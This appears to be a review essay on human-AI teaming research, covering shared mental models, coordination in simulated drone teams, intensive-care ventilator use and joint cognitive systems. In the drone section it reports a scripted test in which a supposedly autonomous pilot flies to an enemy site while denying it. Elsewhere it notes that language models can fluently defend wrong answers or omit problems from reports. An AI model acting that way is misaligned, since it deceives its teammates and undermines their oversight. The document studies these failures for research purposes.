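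The researchers recruited 60 people online and formed ten teams of three people, ten of two people and an AI, and ten of one person and two AIs. Ten more teams consisted only of AIs. Each team played five rounds of five minutes. The AI had learned the game over 200,000 simulated rounds and could not use the chat window.

The all-AI teams scored highest. The mixed teams scored about 17% lower, but about twice as high as the all-human teams. Afterwards, people rated how well their team shared knowledge, trusted one another and interacted. The average rating was 74.8 out of 100 in all-human teams, 43.8 in teams with one AI and 43.0 in teams with two. The paper's abstract lists the mixed teams' ratings as 58% lower than the all-human teams', but they are about 58% of the all-human average, or about 42% lower.

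McNeese and colleagues conclude that perceived team cognition did not predict performance. In their regression, teams that reported more interaction scored lower. But the regression pooled all 30 teams that included people, and pooling alone could produce this result. Suppose all-human teams score 40 when members feel well understood and 30 when they don't, while mixed teams score 80 and 70. Feeling understood then goes with ten extra points in both kinds of team, but a line fitted through all the teams could slope downwards, because members of all-human teams feel better understood and their teams score lower.

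The questionnaire also suits people better than software. One item was about whether teammates consistently showed effective listening skills, but these AIs could not send or receive messages. When a team has only one person, the rating is that person's impression alone, so it can't show that the team shared knowledge.

McNeese and colleagues also measured situation awareness from the teams' behaviour. Their software gave up to three points for sending the right vehicles and up to two for getting them there together. Mixed teams did about as well as all-AI teams, and all-human teams did worse. But a team that sends the right vehicles promptly also scores more in the game, so the measure may add little information beyond the game score.

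The AI's skill probably explains much of the mixed teams' advantage, but not why a second AI added nothing. The screen may also have made some shared knowledge unnecessary, since it showed every player a map of the city and which vehicles had reached each event. An AI that can't talk might do more harm in a clinic, where no screen lists what each colleague has noticed.

In their review *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) mistakenly report that the mixed teams in this experiment did worst. They also found no study that had quantitatively linked shared mental models in human-AI teams to performance. They describe an experiment by Musick and colleagues in which participants said that having an AI on the team made it harder to develop a shared understanding. The "AI" was actually a person, so believing that a teammate is a machine may be enough to weaken people's sense of shared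 knowledge.

### What the person and the AI must know about each other

For an AI to be part of a team's transactive memory, people must know what information it has and when to trust it. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, point out that clinicians may never see information the AI holds if they don't know to ask for it. They add that the standard tools for assessing clinical teamwork don't measure how well people get information from an AI or decide whether to override it.

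The AI also needs some representation of the person, including what she knows and is likely to do next. Lindley and colleagues describe work by Seo and colleagues (2021), who used people's actions in simulated medical scenarios to infer whether team members' models of the task had diverged. But the researchers had to specify in advance the task and how teammates would behave, which is much harder in a real hospital.

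In everyday use, knowledge between a person and an AI can be one-sided. For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI for their work. They had learned which tasks suited the AI, but said that it didn't know what they knew. It could pick up their background during a long chat, but they had to start again in the next one. They trusted it to polish text they had written but checked the facts it supplied, so they lost some of the time that people in a human team save by trusting each other's knowledge. The interviews rely on users' own accounts and can't show how common the problem is.

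In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) surveyed 891 students in the United States and Türkiye to study how people organise their work with AI. Experience with generative AI was related to critical thinking only through two habits: dividing and coordinating the work with the tool, and reworking its output. They measured critical thinking with one yes-or-no question about the student's own behaviour, so the result may partly reflect how students like to see themselves.

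Whether an AI system forgets between sessions is a design choice, and some systems now keep a memory. *Hivemind* (2026) describes systems that automatically record decisions, the reasons for them and lessons from past failures. These systems can capture only what comes up while people work with the AI, so they cannot capture a surgeon's manual skill, for example.

Stored notes can also become misleading. Lindley and colleagues point out that goals and plans can stay on file while their significance changes, a problem they call drift. Suppose an AI's notes say that the radiologist wants a second reading of every dense scan because the old scanner blurred them. If the clinic replaces the scanner and nobody updates the notes, the AI will keep asking for second readings. Adding notes may not help. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which context files made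 AI agents more expensive to run, generally without making them more successful.

A human colleague's abilities usually change slowly enough for others to notice, but an update to an AI can make a person's knowledge of its abilities out of date. A more accurate AI can therefore make a team less accurate.

AI may also weaken colleagues' knowledge of one another's expertise. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a study of software teams, starts from the hypothesis that developers who ask an AI instead of a colleague may lose track of who knows what, because they keep that knowledge current by consulting each other.

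### Transactive memory in intensive care

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, filmed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses in 45 teams of four as they treated a simulated patient in a life-threatening condition. The AI was a ventilator that automatically adjusts a patient's breathing support, and every participant had worked with it for at least six months.

An observer coded the teams' behaviour as 9,850 events, such as looking up information on the ventilator, asking a colleague, suggesting a diagnosis or voicing a doubt. The researchers then calculated how often one kind of event directly followed another. A z-value above 1.96 means the second kind followed the first significantly more often than expected by chance, and one below −1.96 means significantly less often.

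| Sequence of events | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consults the ventilator, then suggests a diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consults the ventilator, then voices a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asks a colleague, then suggests a diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asks a colleague, then voices a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

The better teams did not consult the ventilator significantly more often, but they were more likely to say something new or critical straight afterwards. The evidence is stronger for doubts than for diagnoses. Dividing the difference between two z-values by √2 is a rough way to compare them. This gives 3.0 for doubts but only 1.0 for diagnoses, and chance could easily explain a value of 1.0. Events from the same team influence one another, so the z-values probably overstate how certain the results are.

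Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to voice a doubt when it rests on a machine's data, because they worry less about being blamed. Another possible explanation is that a question to a colleague starts a conversation and is often followed by another question, while someone who reads a screen can give her opinion at once. The study was observational, so it can't show that using the ventilator this way improved care. The knowledge was also one-sided, because the ventilator tracked the patient's breathing but not what the team knew.

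### Common ground with language models

Common ground is the knowledge that people in a conversation share and know they share. If a radiologist tells a colleague that a scan looks "the same as last time", the colleague may ask whether she means the cyst. Questions like this, along with acknowledgements and corrections, are called grounding acts.

Language models seem to do less grounding than people. According to Lindley and colleagues, Omar Shaikh and colleagues (2024) compared the two on existing dialogues and found that models produced fewer grounding acts and appeared to presume common ground. Lindley and colleagues also cite tests by Dombi and colleagues (2025) and Poelitz and colleagues (2026), which found that models can fail to ask clarifying questions, and can resolve an ambiguous phrase while missing a deeper disagreement about the task. For example, if a radiologist asks for a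 shorter report, a model might check how many words the radiologist wants but never find out that the reader is a patient. People also contribute to the problem by giving models little feedback, much of it poor.

Lindley and colleagues argue that giving people and AI agents access to the same files isn't enough. They describe teamwork as a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, drifts and rebuilds it. They based the cycle on studies of two teams and their own work with AI agents, and have not yet tested it on new cases.

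### Reasoning, memory and attention

Gonzalez and colleagues place shared knowledge in a wider framework that draws on research on collective intelligence. They ask what people and AI can each contribute to a team's reasoning, memory and attention, and to coordinating them.

In a radiology clinic, an AI could support reasoning by pointing out that two doctors are applying different recall rules, and the doctors would decide which rule is right. It could support memory by finding similar past cases and showing who on the staff has treated them. The doctors would check whether the records are accurate and current, and add what nobody wrote down. The AI could support attention by scanning every image and moving urgent ones up the list, while people examine the ambiguous or unfamiliar ones. People would also decide who has the final say and when a case needs a second reader, and the AI would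 check that the team follows these rules.

Gonzalez and colleagues also note that people who don't understand an AI's abilities delegate the wrong tasks to it, and that shared knowledge can suffer when AIs outnumber the people on a team. In the NeoCITIES experiment, however, perceived team cognition was almost the same whether people were in the majority or the minority.

The framework can help a clinic notice that no one is responsible for, say, checking old records, but it is harder to test. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend measuring things such as workload balance and recovery from errors, but don't predict how much each would improve results. They also acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes.

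### Whether a machine can share a mental model

One objection to this account is that an AI can't literally share a mental model, because a mental model is part of a person's understanding, while an AI has learned parameters and stored text. Saying that the two share a model might be only a metaphor, and it could mislead people. For example, if an AI can recite a clinic's recall rules, a radiologist might assume that it will also recognise when a rule no longer makes sense.

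Lindley and colleagues reply that they use an agent's "understanding" to mean only the representations it keeps and the actions it takes in the team's context. They distinguish these representations from human mental models and ask whether the person's and the agent's actions are compatible, which an observer can check.

This reply works well for predicting what a team will do. Researchers can't see people's mental models either, so they infer them from ratings and behaviour. But a language model might describe a procedure perfectly and then not follow it. Although people do this too, researchers know much less about when a model's answers predict its actions. A test of shared knowledge therefore has to include what the AI does as well as what it says.

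### Compatible knowledge as a test of integration

On this account, a person and an AI are integrated to the extent that they hold compatible and accurate knowledge of the task, the situation and each other. A researcher could test this by questioning each separately and comparing their answers with each other, with the facts and with their actions.

For example, the radiologist and the AI could each divide 100 scans into those she should read closely and those she can leave to the AI. Suppose she assigns herself 40 scans, the AI assigns her 45, and they agree on 85 of the 100. If they chose at random with the same totals, they would agree on about 51. On 5 of the other 15, both would do the main reading, which wastes a little time. On the remaining 10, each would leave it to the other, and a tumour could go unnoticed.

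The researcher would then check whether the division was sensible, since the radiologist and the AI can agree and both be wrong. Repeating the test after an update or in a new session would show whether their knowledge of each other had lasted.

A pair can pass this test and still show no synergy, because the radiologist and the AI may understand each other perfectly even if she has nothing to add to its readings. A pair can also show synergy without passing if a formula combines their answers. The studies of NeoCITIES and intensive care each covered only part of the test. McNeese and colleagues asked people for their impressions and scored what the teams did, while Bienefeld and colleagues recorded how clinicians used the ventilator. Neither examined what the machine represented about its human teammates.

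## Live coordination in human-AI teams

The theory of interactive team cognition holds that a team's thinking consists of what its members pass to one another as they work. It addresses failures that can occur even when members agree on their roles. Suppose a radiologist and her AI agree about who reads which scans, and the AI finds an old scan showing that a patch has grown. They can still miss a tumour if the AI's alert reaches her an hour after she has signed the report. Comparing what each knew about the other's job would not reveal that the information arrived too late.

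### Team cognition as an activity

In 2013, Nancy Cooke and colleagues set out the theory that team cognition is an activity, something a team does. Cooke later summarised the theory in *Team Cognition as Interaction*. Because the activity happens between people, researchers have to measure it at the level of the team, and averaging the members' questionnaires would miss it. It also depends on context, so how a team coordinates in routine conditions is a poor guide to how it will coordinate in an emergency.

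The theory doesn't require team members to have compatible mental models in advance. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, explains that the team instead assembles the knowledge it needs by interacting. One of Josten's examples is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS Fitzgerald and the ACX Crystal, which followed poor communication between the destroyer's bridge and its combat information centre. A researcher who focuses on shared knowledge would ask whether the crews in the two rooms had the same picture of the traffic, and might teach each crew how the other works. A researcher who follows Cooke would look at which reports passed between the rooms and when, and would have the crews practise passing them.

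The theory is convenient for studying teams that include machines because researchers can log an AI's messages without deciding whether it understands anything. But Josten counts an exchange as evidence of team cognition only if it carries information about the task, someone takes up that information, and it changes the team's understanding or plans. Alerts that a radiologist ignores would not qualify, however many the AI sent.

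### The simulated drone task

Much of the evidence on human-AI teams comes from one laboratory task, in which three team members operate a simulated drone and photograph targets on the ground. The navigator knows the route and the restrictions at each target, the pilot flies the drone, and the photographer sets the camera, so nobody can do the task alone. They communicate only by text chat. At each target, the navigator sends the pilot the details (information), the pilot and photographer agree on altitude and airspeed (negotiation), and the photographer tells the other two whether the photo is good (feedback).

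Researchers distinguish between pushing information (sending it before anyone asks) and pulling it (asking for it). If a navigator takes 30 seconds to notice and answer a question, a pilot who has to ask for the altitude limit at each of 12 targets will spend six minutes of a 40-minute mission waiting. A navigator who sends the limits ahead of time removes the wait, but has to anticipate what the pilot will need and when.

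### A human pilot who passed for a machine

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) summarises three experiments with this task. In the first, 60 students formed 20 teams, and the pilot was always an ordinary participant. In ten of the teams, the researchers told the navigator and photographer, without the pilot's knowledge, that the pilot was a synthetic agent.

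People who thought their pilot was a machine liked the pilot more, found the work less demanding and made more suggestions to it. But they planned less, and their teams were less efficient at getting good photographs. The pilots in both groups were randomly chosen people, so their abilities can't explain these differences.

The ordinary teams had met their pilot when they signed their consent forms together, whereas the other teams never saw theirs. This might account for some of the ordinary teams' extra planning, so the belief that the pilot was a machine may not fully explain the difference.

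### Measuring how far a pattern repeats

To measure coordination without asking anyone's opinion, the researchers recorded whether each team member sent a message in each minute of a mission. They then used a method called joint recurrence quantification analysis, which looks for minutes that match. Two minutes match if all three members did the same thing in both, for instance if only the navigator wrote. The most important result is determinism, the share of matches that belong to a repeated sequence:

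determinism = matches within repeated sequences / all matches

In this small example, A is a minute in which only the navigator writes, B is a minute in which the pilot and photographer write, and C is a minute of silence. The table shows three teams over six minutes, where any sequence of two or more minutes counts.

| Six minutes | Matching pairs of minutes | Pairs within a repeated sequence | Determinism |
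|---|---|---|---|
| A B C A B C | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| A B C C A B | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| A B C B A C | 3 | 0 | 0% |

All three teams have two minutes of each kind. The top team repeats its whole sequence, the middle one repeats only A B, and the bottom one never does the same two things in the same order.

Determinism depends on when people write, not what they write, and silence also counts as a pattern. A team that sent nothing for six minutes would have 15 matching pairs, 14 of them within repeated sequences, so its determinism would be 93%. In the experiments, high determinism in one team with a software pilot tended to come from periods when all three members were silent.

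### Rigid, unstable and metastable teams

The second experiment had 30 teams, ten for each of three kinds of pilot. One kind was a software agent built on ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thinking. It could process only limited English, and an ambiguous message could confuse it or make it malfunction. The other two were an ordinary participant and a trained experimenter with a script for asking the right questions at the right times.

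| Pilot | Overall performance | Efficiency at targets | Unexpected problems overcome | Pattern of messages | Determinism of one example team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software agent | Lower | Lowest | Fewer | Rigid | 52% |
| Ordinary participant | Lower | Middle | Fewer | Unstable | 34% |
| Trained experimenter | Highest | Highest | More | Metastable | 47% |

The percentages describe three individual teams in one mission each. But *Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* reports the same order for the groups as a whole: teams with the software agent were the most rigid, and teams of ordinary participants were the least stable. A metastable team is between the two, with a recognisable routine that it can leave when something unexpected happens.

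The researchers conclude that too much stability and too little both harm a team. Three groups are weak evidence for this, particularly because the group with intermediate stability had an expert pilot, who would probably help a team take better photographs whatever its pattern of messages.

No particular level of determinism identifies a good team. In the first experiment, an example team that knew its pilot was human had a determinism of 46%, which counted as relatively unpredictable compared with 77.6% for a team that believed its pilot was synthetic. In the second experiment, the metastable team had a determinism of 47%.

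Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, studied the same three kinds of team using entropy, a measure of how many different arrangements a system passes through. When conditions changed, teams with the software agent reorganised their messages, controls and flying less. Teams with the trained experimenter reorganised all three more and adapted to more of the unexpected problems. The teams of ordinary participants reorganised their messages relatively little, which seems to conflict with the description of their communication as unstable. Both results could be right, because a team can use few arrangements in an unpredictable order, but whether a team counts as flexible then depends on the measure.

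### Why anticipation mattered

The two human groups in the second experiment pushed more information than they pulled, while teams with the software agent pulled more than they pushed. Teams that pushed more tended to perform better and overcome more problems. The software pilot could ask for what it needed but did not know in time what its teammates needed, and the researchers think its passivity spread to its teammates. They call this entrainment, in which one member's way of communicating gradually changes everyone else's.

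Teams might send information before being asked because they are already good, so a correlation can't show that doing so helps. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, by Johnson, Demir and colleagues, gives stronger evidence from an experiment in which 30 teams received one of three kinds of training before flying with a person posing as an autonomous agent. Teams coached in timely exchange of information had higher anticipation ratios (information sent relative to information requested), photographed targets faster and recovered from more of the agent's failures.

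### Failures and a hijacked pilot

The third experiment tested how teams cope when technology fails. The pilot was a trained experimenter who imitated the software agent's limited vocabulary, and the navigator and photographer believed it was a machine. Teams flew ten missions in two sessions, a week or two apart, and met three kinds of trouble:

- In an automation failure, a display lost information, such as the distance to the next target.
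- In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the team needed.
- In a cyber-attack, which came once, near the end of the last mission, the pilot flew the drone to an enemy site while denying it.

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) report in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that teams overcame 65% of automation failures, 64% of autonomy failures and only 41% of cyber-attacks. The attack was hard to overcome even though the experimenters had pointed out the forbidden site to the navigators during training. As the missions went on, teams scored higher, pushed more information, pulled less, and recovered from more automation failures but fewer autonomy failures.

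The researchers say that more flexible teams overcame more failures, but their account of two example teams is confusing. They measured how repetitive each team's messages were, as a percentage called determinism. The better team overcame every failure in the last mission and had a determinism of 48%. The worse team overcame only the automation failure and had a determinism of 54%. By these figures, the better team's messages were less repetitive, yet the researchers call them "more rigid" and then credit flexibility in their conclusion.

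*Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) analyses what appears to be the same experiment as the 2019 summary, although it reports 22 teams and the summary reports 20. Its example of a good team has a determinism of 56% and its example of a poor team 51%, the reverse of the order in the 2019 summary. In both papers, all members of the better team wrote more during each failure, while the worse team's navigator took no part in dealing with the autonomy failure.

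Across all the teams, Demir and colleagues found that those with more predictable messages recovered from more autonomy failures, while a moderate level of predictability worked best for automation failures. This fits what each failure required. In an automation failure, a display went blank and all three members had to pool what they could still see. In an autonomy failure, the pilot malfunctioned and the people had to send it the correct information repeatedly until it responded correctly. So a rigid pattern can be the right response to some disruptions, and "flexible" better describes a team that changes its pattern to suit the failure than one whose messages never repeat.

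The team patterns explained 28% of the variation in recovery from autonomy failures and 11% for automation failures. These statistics are less certain than they look because the analysis appears to treat 88 observations as independent. The observations come from two people in each of 22 teams, measured twice, and both people in a team share the same message pattern.

In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues measure when a team reorganises, which avoids the question of which coordination pattern is best. In two drone experiments, teams reorganised more during failures than in routine flight. The timing of the change correlated consistently with how efficiently teams photographed targets, and less consistently with their overall mission scores.

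### Trust in the drone pilot

McNeese and colleagues reported that trust in the supposedly synthetic pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 out of 5 between the two sessions. They describe the rating scale in both directions, so 5 is taken to mean strong agreement here, as it does in their analysis. The decline was reasonable because the pilot kept failing. Trust fell in teams at every level of performance, although Demir and colleagues cite another analysis in which it fell in high-performing teams and stayed about the same in low-performing ones.

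Teams with a moderate amount of trust in the pilot recovered best from its failures. Trust explained only 12% of the variation, but the pattern fits Lee and See's idea of calibration. Someone who trusts the pilot too much may not notice its failures, and someone who has given up on it may stop sending the information it needs to recover.

Demir and colleagues also found that trust was lowest in teams with a determinism of about 19% and rose as communication became more predictable. Too much predictability was associated with poorer recovery from automation failures, so a predictable routine may increase trust in an AI while making the team less able to handle such failures.

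People did not always anticipate a teammate's needs more when they trusted that teammate more. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied 30 teams, apparently the ones in the training experiment, that flew one routine mission and then four with failures. During the failures, people sent each other more information without being asked. They, and particularly the navigators, also tended to send more to the pilot while trusting it less. The pilot's script never had it volunteer information.

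Bhatti and colleagues conclude that trust and anticipatory sharing between the two people rose together, but they also report that the navigators' trust in the photographer was higher before the failures. They report a decrease in sharing between people and the AI in the abstract but an increase in the results. Because the failures always came after the routine mission, some changes may only reflect time spent together.

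Bhatti and colleagues suggest that anticipatory sharing could serve as a measure of trust, but it would be a bad measure when the AI is failing. A radiologist who notices that her AI is confusing two patients will send it more corrections because she trusts it less.

Teaching people about an AI's limits does not by itself improve their coordination. In the training experiment, trust in the agent held up better over time in the group that learned about its shortcomings, but that group performed no better than teams that had neither this training nor the communication coaching.

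### From scripted pilots to language models

In slides for a 2019 talk, Cooke explains that having people pose as machines lets the needs of teams guide the development of autonomous systems. The drawback is that the results are about an imagined machine, in this case one modelled on software from the 2010s. No one seems to have published a repeat of the drone experiments with a language model as pilot, so how far the results apply to one is partly guesswork.

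A language model would probably avoid some of the software agent's problems. It would not malfunction because a navigator phrased something loosely, and people would not need a sheet of approved phrases to talk to it. But the agent's poor English can't have been the only problem, since the pilots in the first experiment wrote naturally and their teams still planned less when they thought the pilot was synthetic. That effect may also have weakened since the researchers first published it in 2014, because people presumably expected far less of machines then.

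Anticipating what teammates need seems more likely to remain difficult. A chatbot that only replies to messages cannot send information unprompted. An AI agent that monitors a job can, but it has to judge which of its many observations a busy person needs now.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) offers indirect evidence. It compares people who worked with an AI partner on advertisements with people who worked with another person. Those who realised that their partner was an AI sent more messages about the task and fewer personal ones. Personal messages were associated with higher productivity in human pairs, while task messages were associated with better performance in human-AI pairs. These are only correlations, and making an advertisement rarely depends on a message arriving within seconds.

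*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) used a task closer to the drone task, because teams controlled a moving system together. Teams with an AI member talked less often and for less time than all-human teams, and the researchers suggest that this may have lowered their performance. The AI, which controlled the thrust, spoke more than its human teammates. The people therefore seem to have talked less when working with the AI, as some of the drone teams did. The difference in how often teams talked was barely significant (p = 0.048).

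The scripted failures may also be easier to handle than a language model's. A blank display is obvious, whereas a model can give a wrong answer fluently and defend it when questioned. The scripted failure closest to this was the hijacked pilot, which denied where it was going, and the drone teams handled that failure worst. Josten reviewed 51 publications on team cognition at sea and in similar work, and calls for long-term studies and tests of interventions in real operations.

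### Coordination that survives disruption as a test of integration

On this account, a person and an AI are integrated if their coordination is flexible and anticipatory and survives disruption. A clinic could test this by recording the messages among a radiologist, a technician and an AI during an ordinary hour and during an hour when the image archive fails or the AI starts mixing up patients' records. It would then check whether people got what they needed without asking, whether the pattern of messages changed when the trouble began and settled afterwards, and whether the scans were still read accurately.

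Suppose the team sends 36 pieces of unrequested information and makes 12 requests in the ordinary hour, an anticipation ratio of 3. When the archive fails, the team sends only 10 pieces and makes 20 requests, so the ratio falls to 0.5, because nobody knows what anyone else can see. If the ratio is back to 3 ten minutes later, the team has adapted. If it stays at 0.5 until the archive returns, the team could coordinate only while everything worked. The researcher would also have to read the messages, since an AI that sent 200 useless alerts would greatly raise the ratio.

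This test works for jobs that no member can do alone, unlike a test for synergy, which compares the team with its best member. In the drone task, a navigator or pilot working alone has no score to compare with the team's. The test also requires no assumption about what the AI knows or represents. A team could pass even if its members would describe their work differently in a questionnaire.

The test fits some jobs badly. An AI that only marks scans barely interacts with the radiologist, so the pair would fail the test even if her readings with its help were excellent. Researchers also haven't agreed on how much change counts as flexible. The drone experiments don't settle this, because the same repetitive messages that helped a team recover from a pilot's confusion could hinder it when a display failed.

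## The person and the machine as one joint cognitive system

People and machines that together keep a process under control can be treated as one unit, called a joint cognitive system. A process is something that keeps changing while they act on it, such as a ship's course or a patient's breathing. Controlling it means holding it near its goal and bringing it back when something disturbs it. If a patient's breathing tube slips and a nurse and a ventilator together restore the patient's oxygen, the system has kept control, whichever of the two noticed first. Engineers who study ships, aircraft and power plants often judge a crew and its machines by whether they keep this kind of control.

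### The system as the unit

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods introduced this approach in their 1983 paper *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted in 1999). Research on people and machines had until then dealt mainly with the physical side of the work, and they wanted to study the thinking as well. The name caused some confusion because it can mean either systems engineering from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems, as Hollnagel explains in a passage quoted in *Engineering Cognitive Systems* (2017). He and Woods meant the second. In their sense, a cognitive system uses knowledge of the world to pursue goals, so a person can be one, and so can a person and a machine together.

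In *Cognitive Technologies* (AI Magazine, 1985), Woods applied the idea of a joint cognitive system to AI advisers. He imagined a computer consultant of the kind companies were then building, which asks the user for data and offers a solution that she accepts or rejects. The designers consider the machine a success if its solutions are usually right. But they have also left the user to collect its data and catch its bad answers, without planning for either job.

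The second job puts her in what Woods calls a responsibility/authority double-bind. She is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject the machine's answer. If a mistaken override would have serious consequences for her, she may never override the machine, or she may find reasons to reject everything. Doctors who refer a patient to a specialist usually hand over the responsibility along with the authority, but a radiologist using an AI is still responsible for a missed tumour whether she followed the AI or not. She also needs skill to catch the AI's errors, and she may lose that skill if she stops working through cases herself.

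Woods expected such a pair to do no better than the machine alone, and possibly worse. He wanted the person and machine together to outperform either one alone, which researchers now call synergy, but he thought designers would achieve this only by changing what the machine does for the person. His model came from studies of how human advisers helped computer users at a university. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser took charge, asked for a few facts and announced a solution, often to a problem slightly different from the user's real one. In the better sessions, the adviser and user worked out together what the problem was. A machine adviser modelled on the better sessions would criticise the radiologist's plan, warn her of side effects, or remind her that she has not yet compared the scan with the previous one.

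According to the University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* page, the most stable version of the theory is in two books by Hollnagel and Woods, *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations* (2005) and *Joint Cognitive Systems: Patterns* (2006). The page also notes strong links to resilience engineering, the study of how organisations cope with disturbances they did not plan for.

### Why dividing up the tasks is not enough

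The traditional way to design work for people and machines is to list the tasks and give each one to whoever does it better. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) criticized one assumption behind this method, that a machine can take over a task without changing the others. They called this assumption the substitution myth.

Suppose a clinic lets its AI clear the 60 most obviously normal scans out of every 100 and leaves the other 40 to the radiologist. This changes the kind of work she does as well as the amount. Every scan she now sees is difficult, tumours are more common among them than she is used to, and she rarely sees the ordinary scans that taught her what normal looks like. She also has a new task, deciding how far to trust the AI's 60 clearances. She may do better or worse than before.

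Christoffersen and Woods argued that, because a person and an automated partner depend on each other's work, the person must be able to see what the partner is doing and will do next, and to redirect it smoothly when they see a need.

### What a machine needs to be a team player

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) bases its list of challenges on what people need in order to act together. They must be able to predict and redirect one another, and they must maintain common ground. They also enter into a Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to work toward shared goals, repair misunderstandings, and give notice before dropping out. Drivers on a motorway have such an agreement, and one who is rushing somebody to hospital switches on the hazard lights to warn the others that he may stop keeping to it.

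| Challenge | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | Accept the joint goal and its role, and signal when it can't carry on |
| 2. Adequate models | Keep track of what the others intend and whether they are in trouble |
| 3. Predictability | Behave as the others expect, and predict what they will do |
| 4. Directability | Let people change what it does as conditions change |
| 5. Status and intentions | Make its state, limits and next actions obvious |
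| 6. Interpreting signals | Understand the others' signals, including pauses and haste |
| 7. Goal negotiation | Discuss its goals and change them |
| 8. Collaboration | Treat plans as provisional and open to the others' changes |
| 9. Attention management | Point people to what matters without flooding them |
| 10. Cost control | Keep the effort of coordinating low for everyone |

Some requirements for human-machine teamwork conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits may become harder to predict, and the operator may then be reluctant to adapt to it. Telling people more about the machine's state takes up their attention, which adds to the effort of coordinating.

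Klein and colleagues give an aviation example of a machine failing to signal trouble. When ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. The crew may learn of the ice only when the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to handle. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues say that in practice it tends to go off too early, so that the machine interrupts constantly, or too late to be useful. A good human copilot would mention having to hold the wheel further and further over.

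Klein and colleagues thought that no automation that existed in 2004 or was on the horizon could fully enter into a Basic Compact, and that later machines might be teammates in the way that a young child or novice can be. Language models have made parts of the list look easier, since people can now tell a machine in ordinary words to change its goal. The fifth challenge is still hard because a model that hedges unreliably, or omits a problem from its report, gives its user little idea of when it is close to its limits.

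### Coactive design

In *Coactive Design*, Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) tried to turn these principles into a procedure for engineers. (This is not the Johnson of the drone-team training experiment.) They start from interdependence, the relationships through which people and machines manage their need for one another. A hard dependency exists when one party can't do the job without the other, as when a robot can't lift a heavy object alone. A soft dependency exists when a party could manage alone but would do better with help, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. In their experience, great teams differ from good ones mostly in how well they handle soft dependencies.

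Relying on a partner creates new needs. A guide dog can find the way for a blind person, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Johnson and colleagues group these needs under observability, predictability and directability, and all three apply to both the person and the machine. The designer lists every subtask, rates how well each party could do it and how well the other could help, and then works out who must see, predict or direct what.

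Johnson's team used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each team controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. The rules rewarded teams for sending little data, to encourage robots that worked alone. Johnson's team accepted a smaller reward so that the operator could stay involved. It came first among 26 qualifying teams with 52 points, and the runner-up had 39.

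The hose task shows how the design changed. At first the team recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. This often failed, because the robot couldn't detect whether it was holding the hose and the operator had no chance to check. Stepping through the script one action at a time let the operator check, but any failure still meant starting again. In the final version the operator could see the next action and then change, repeat or skip it. Over five competition runs the team used 50 scripts, and only half ran without the operator stepping in. The team recovered from all eight failures.

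The team also kept an old, clumsy way of moving the robot's arm joint by joint, which it used for about 1% of arm commands. The team reported that it would have failed three runs without this control. A designer who removed rarely used controls for efficiency would have removed this one.

A contest can't isolate the effect of a design method. The winning team had also worked hard on reliable walking, and it was judging a method it had invented. The recoveries are better evidence than the ranking because they came from the operator's ability to see and change what the robot was about to do.

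### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty as a case of people trusting automation too much. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), also contains a good deal about what the machines did not make clear. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket the next evening with 1,509 people aboard, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

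The autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. Early in the voyage the receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and takes no account of wind and current. The receiver gave four signs of the change:

- It chirped like a wristwatch alarm, for one second in all.
- It showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high.
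- It marked its data as invalid, in a code meant for other equipment.
- It closed a switch that could set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

The autopilot kept following the positions. Its manufacturer had thought that Loran-C, a separate radio-navigation system, would take over if the GPS data failed, and did not know that the GPS receiver would switch to dead reckoning instead.

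The officers all knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and took it for the buoy, though glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. The second officer did not see the next buoy, but the GPS showed the ship on track, and he told the master that he had seen it. Lookouts later reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer did not act on any of these reports.

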